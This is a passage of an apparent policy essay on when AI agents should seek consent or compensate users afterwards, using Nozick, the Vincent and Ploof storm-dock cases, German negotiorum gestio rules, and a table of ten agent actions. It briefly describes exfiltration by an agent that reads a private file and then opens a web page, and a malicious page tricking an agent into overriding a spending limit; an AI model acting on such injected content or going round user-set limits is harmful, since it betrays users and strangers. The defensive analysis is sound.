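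### Five conditions

None of these works offers a complete rule for AI agents, but a rule can be put together from them. Some actions do too little harm for anyone to worry about, such as a web search. For the rest, paying afterwards is enough only if:

1. someone can measure the loss;
2. money replaces what the victim lost;
3. the victim will notice the harm in time to claim;
4. whoever owes the money can pay it;
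5. the victim accepted the arrangement.

If an action harms several people, all five conditions have to hold for each of them. Any one condition can look sufficient if you consider only cases where the others also hold.

**Compensation works only if someone can measure the loss.** Otherwise the provider will argue for a low figure and the victim for a high one, and nobody can decide how large a bond or premium should be. *Quantifying Trust* limits its loss model to money for clarity, and warns that the total loss is hard to limit in advance once an agent holds passwords, datasets or other things it could disclose. Even when a loss can be measured, money may not replace what was lost. Suppose a user asks an agent to sell some old jewellery, and the agent includes their grandmother's ring. Even if the ring sells for its exact market value of $400, the user can't buy another one with the money.

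**Money replaces what the victim lost.** Goodin calls this means-replacing compensation. It seems to settle the victim's complaint if it is paid, but the victim may never claim it. For example, an agent that signs a user up for a $9 monthly subscription has taken only money, which can be fully repaid. But if the user doesn't read their statements for two years, they will have lost $216 without receiving any compensation.

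The replacement also has to arrive before the user needs it. If a user has $300 in the bank and rent due tomorrow, a refund in ten days comes too late to pay the rent.

**The victim will notice.** The victim also has to work out that an agent was responsible, which is much easier for the user than for a stranger. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that people who never delegated anything to an agent need their own way to challenge what it did. For example, a customer should be able to get a wrong entry in their file corrected without access to an employee's agent. Even a victim who notices the harm may still get nothing if the startup that caused it can't afford to pay.

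**The payer can pay.** Nozick worries that this condition can stop people from doing things that would have turned out harmless. A driver with epilepsy might never have an accident, and a driving ban makes ordinary life much harder in a society built around cars. He proposes that those who gain safety from the ban compensate the driver for the disadvantage it imposes. He doesn't extend this to a manufacturer that wants to use an unusually dangerous process and has other ways to make a living. A company selling uninsured agents looks much more like the manufacturer, so it seems fair to make it post a bond or buy insurance at its own expense. Being able to pay isn't enough to permit an action, so a trillion-dollar company has no right to leak people's diagnoses even if it could afford to compensate them all.

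**The victim accepted the arrangement.** The story of the house shows why the first four conditions aren't enough. The loss had a price, the owner could have bought a similar house, they certainly noticed, and the money was available, but they hadn't agreed to the arrangement. Acceptance can be general, which is why an act-and-compensate design takes less effort than asking every time. For example, a user can agree once that the agent may buy groceries and that the provider will refund its mistakes.

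A user's acceptance of compensation terms isn't enough on its own either. If a user clicks through terms that cap compensation at $100 and the agent then deletes ten years of their photos, it would be strange to say that $100 settles the matter.

Risks to strangers are the hard case. Nozick discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let everyone impose normal risks on everyone else, because each gains the same freedom. This is fairly convincing for drivers, but Nozick objects that some people bear the risks without getting the benefit, such as children who die before they are old enough to impose any. People who don't use agents are in a milder version of that position, since other people's agents can leak their addresses and they get little in return. A legislature can accept the risk on their behalf, as legislatures have with cars, but a provider can't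 do so through its terms of service.

### Ten actions

The first three conditions depend on the action, while the last two depend mostly on the provider and its terms. The table therefore covers only cases where the provider can pay and the user has accepted a clear promise of compensation.

| What the agent does wrongly | Can someone measure the loss? | Does money replace it? | Will the victim notice in time? | Verdict |
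|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys shoes in the wrong size | Yes | Yes | Yes, on delivery | Pay afterwards |
| Books the $280 flight for Saturday | The fare, but often not a missed event | Only if the trip can wait | Perhaps not until Friday | Pay afterwards if the dates are flexible; otherwise ask just before payment |
| Buys 100 shares instead of 10 | Yes, if the terms say on what date | Yes | Usually | Pay afterwards, up to a cap |
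| Deletes a table that has a backup | Yes, in lost rows and downtime | Mostly, once the backup is restored | Usually | Pay afterwards, if someone has tested the backup |
| Sends an email | Rarely | Not if it reveals a secret | Sometimes | Ask, except for routine messages |
| Posts in public under the user's name | No | No | Yes, but after others have read it | Ask |
| Discloses medical records | No | No | Often not | Ask the patient |
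| Signs a lease | Partly | It covers the rent but not the home | Yes | Ask |
| Makes a medical decision | No | Rarely | Sometimes too late | Ask the patient |
| Sends cryptocurrency to the wrong address | Yes | Yes | Usually | Pay afterwards for small sums; otherwise ask |

The cryptocurrency transfer is the most surprising row. Recourse excludes irreversible transfers, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades the actions of financial agents by how hard they are to undo, also classes moving funds as irreversible. But a provider can compensate for an action that no one can reverse, and in this case it can fully replace the loss by sending the user the same number of coins, even if the price has changed.

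Payouts should be kept small to limit fraud, because users could provoke mistakes to collect them, as they could under verifiable agent insurance. A provider that refunds a mistaken transfer doesn't recover the money, and it can't easily tell whether the user owns the "wrong" address.

The stock trade needs a short deadline for a different reason, which is that the user could otherwise wait to see how the price moves before deciding whether to complain. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* counts a trade as partially reversible while the trader can still cancel it, and after that the result depends on the market. Say the user notices that the agent has bought 90 extra shares at $50 each. If the user has a month to complain, they can keep the shares if the price rises to $54, for a gain of $360, or claim $360 from the provider if it falls to $46. If both are equally likely, this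 choice is worth an average of $180 to the user and costs the provider the same. If the user must object within a day of being told, the price has much less time to move.

If an agent signs the wrong lease, compensating the user may take much less than the full rent. A twelve-month lease at $2,000 a month totals $24,000, but if the landlord will release the tenant for two months' rent, the loss is $4,000. Money won't recover the apartment the user wanted, though, if someone else has taken it by then. Asking first also takes almost no effort, because people sign a lease once a year at most and are likely to read the question.

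A quick tap on a phone may not be enough for actions that need consent, because few of Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should get beforehand. For instance, before an agent sends medical records, the patient should see which records it will send and to whom, and a second check could compare the recipient's address with the clinic's.

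### Cases near the line

Email shows how badly reversibility works as the only guide to when an agent should ask first. A message saying "I'll be ten minutes late" can't be unsent, but that doesn't matter. Waghmare and Sufi grade tools from R0, for those that only read, to R4, the most serious class, which covers anything meant for outsiders. They drafted grades for 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that do more than read, 115 (57%) ended up in R4. If an agent asked before every such action, its user would soon stop reading the requests. Waghmare and Sufi themselves say that reversibility doesn't replace judging how severe the harm could be.

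People also disagree about how to grade an action. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 draft grades, his ratings matched 75, were higher for 67 and were lower for 6. An AI had proposed most of his ratings, so this isn't a clean measure of human disagreement. Part of the difference came from whether to count the chance that an outsider would see a change before someone reversed it. If the grade decides whether the agent asks, a provider that wants fewer prompts has a reason to grade low, so someone else should probably check the grades.

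Whether a command's effects are recoverable can change from one day to the next. In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, Recourse allowed 14 changes to a test repository managed by Git, a program that keeps old versions of code. The lost work was still in Git's log in 8 cases, but Git had already cleared it out in the other 6.

What the agent did earlier matters too. Reading a private file and opening a web page are each harmless alone, but an agent that opens a page after reading the file could be sending the file's contents to a stranger in the web address. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that moves such a request up to R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. In recorded runs from earlier benchmarks, it would have required permission before all 29 harmful actions they could trace to an attack, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based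 on whether a tool reads or writes. It would have added only nine prompts across 1,209 ordinary runs. But either rule would have produced about 1.6 prompts per run, which is a lot for an agent that does many small jobs.

### What changes with scale

Losses too small for anyone to claim can still add up. Nozick gives the example of a factory whose pollution does 20 cents' worth of harm to every person in the country. Nobody will sue over 20 cents, however large the total, so he suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of everyone affected. Similarly, if an agent's rounding error overcharges 10 million users by 20 cents each, the total is $2 million, but hardly anyone will spend ten minutes filling in a form to get 20 cents back. The third condition therefore fails even for users who notice the error. The remedy is for the provider to pay users back without waiting for claims, which is easy if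 it already knows whom it overcharged.

Small risks add up in the same way. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance each day of leaking its user's address, each user faces little risk, but across 100 million users it leaks an average of 100 addresses a day. Nozick recognizes that people have a reason to object to the total risk, but that banning every action that contributes to it would be too strict. Requiring the provider to switch the feature off once leaks across all users reach a set limit would fit his reasoning better than a rule about any single action.

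Even for the same user, the amount of money involved can determine whether an action needs consent. A provider might refund a $30 mistake without question, but it will want to investigate a $30,000 one, and the user has to live without the money in the meantime. So a sensible mandate might let the agent buy household goods for up to $50 and require consent above that, even though a $500 mistake meets the first two conditions as easily as a $5 one.

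### When consent is out of reach

One night in November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a storm too violent for tugs to come out. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock all night and did $500 of damage.

The dock's owners sued, and in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910) the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by letting it damage the dock. If the ropes had snapped through nobody's fault and the storm had thrown the ship against some other dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing. The court compared the crew to a starving man, who may take food without moral guilt but should pay for it when he can.

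Two judges dissented. They saw the damage as an unavoidable accident, and thought that anyone who builds a dock and does business with ships takes the risk of storms. They also found it odd that liability should depend on the new ropes, since by the majority's reasoning the shipowner would have owed nothing if the original ropes had held.

The Supreme Court of Minnesota also cited a Vermont case, *Ploof v. Putnam*, in which a ship tied up at a private dock in a storm without permission. The dock owner's representative untied it, and the dock owner had to pay for the resulting damage. Together, the two cases mean that the emergency turns a property rule into a liability rule: a dock owner can't refuse a ship in a storm but can bill the ship's owner afterwards.

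In *Vincent*, the only one of the five conditions missing was the dock owners' acceptance. The jury could put a figure on the damage, money could repair the dock, the owners knew what had happened, and there was a shipping company to pay for it. The case is therefore a good reason to drop the acceptance condition in an emergency, but it gives little support for dropping the other four. It would do little to justify an agent publishing a stranger's medical records, even if that were the only way to rescue its user's business.

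The crew of the *Reynolds* used somebody else's property to save their employer's. It is a different matter to step in for the sake of the person whose property it is, as when a neighbour mends the roof of a family that is away. Civil-law countries have a doctrine for this that goes back to Roman law, called *negotiorum gestio*, or managing another's affairs uninvited. In the German Civil Code (sections 677 to 683), the main rules are:

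- The neighbour must act in the owner's interest and follow the owner's wishes, including what the owner would presumably want.
- The neighbour must tell the owner as soon as possible and wait for a decision, unless waiting is dangerous.
- If the neighbour meets those standards, the owner has to repay reasonable expenses.
- If the neighbour should have realised that the owner would object, the neighbour pays for any damage that follows, even if the work was careful.
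- If the neighbour was averting an immediate danger, they are liable only for deliberate harm or gross negligence.

Under French law, someone who starts the work must also carry on until the owner can take over, so the neighbour can't leave the roof half repaired. By contrast, English and American law usually gives uninvited helpers no right to repayment, though there are exceptions, such as for emergency medical care.

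A user's own agent isn't quite uninvited, because it already has instructions. Section 665 of the German Civil Code allows someone carrying out instructions to depart from them if they can reasonably assume that the person who gave them would approve. Again, they must first give notice and wait for an answer, unless delay is risky. These rules apply to people and companies, so at most they would bind the agent's provider, but they would still make a good specification for the software.

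### An agent whose user can't be reached

The case for acting without permission is clearest when the agent can stop an irreversible harm with a reversible step. Suppose an agent that looks after a small company's server sees an intruder copying customer records at 3 a.m., and the owner doesn't answer. Taking the server offline interrupts business for a few hours, but the owner can switch it back on in the morning, whereas nobody can undo the theft of the records. The agent should take the server offline and keep trying to reach the owner. It shouldn't break into the intruder's computer to delete the copies, since that computer may well belong to another victim.

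A cheap fare that appears at 3 a.m. is not an emergency, because the user would lose a bargain rather than something they already have. The user also sleeps every night, so the provider could have asked the day before what to do about cheap fares, whereas nobody could have expected a storm as bad as the one in *Vincent*. If ordinary sleep counted as being unreachable, an agent could always avoid asking for consent by waiting until its user was asleep.

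A harder case is when an airline cancels a user's second flight of the day while the user is in the air and offline. The last seat on another airline costs $380, and the user's limit is $300. The agent should first check whether the original airline will rebook the user for free, or whether any airline will hold a seat without payment. If neither is possible, a refundable ticket is much easier to defend than a nonrefundable one, because the user can still reject it after landing.

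The agent is still only guessing that the user would want the seat, which doesn't give it permission to buy. If the wallet enforces the $300 limit, the agent shouldn't look for a way around it, however sure it is. An agent that can override a limit whenever it believes there is an emergency can be tricked into doing so by a malicious web page. It is better for the user to decide beforehand, while there is time to think, and give the agent a mandate that allows, say, another $150 for a refundable ticket if a cancellation would leave the user stranded.

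If there is no such allowance and no hard limit, the German rules suggest a fair way to divide the cost. If the agent tried to reach the user and had good reason to think they would want the seat, the user should pay the $380, even if they would rather have stayed the night. If the user had said "never more than $300, whatever happens", the provider should pay. The agent should record when and how it tried to reach the user, because the provider will be the one arguing that nobody answered.
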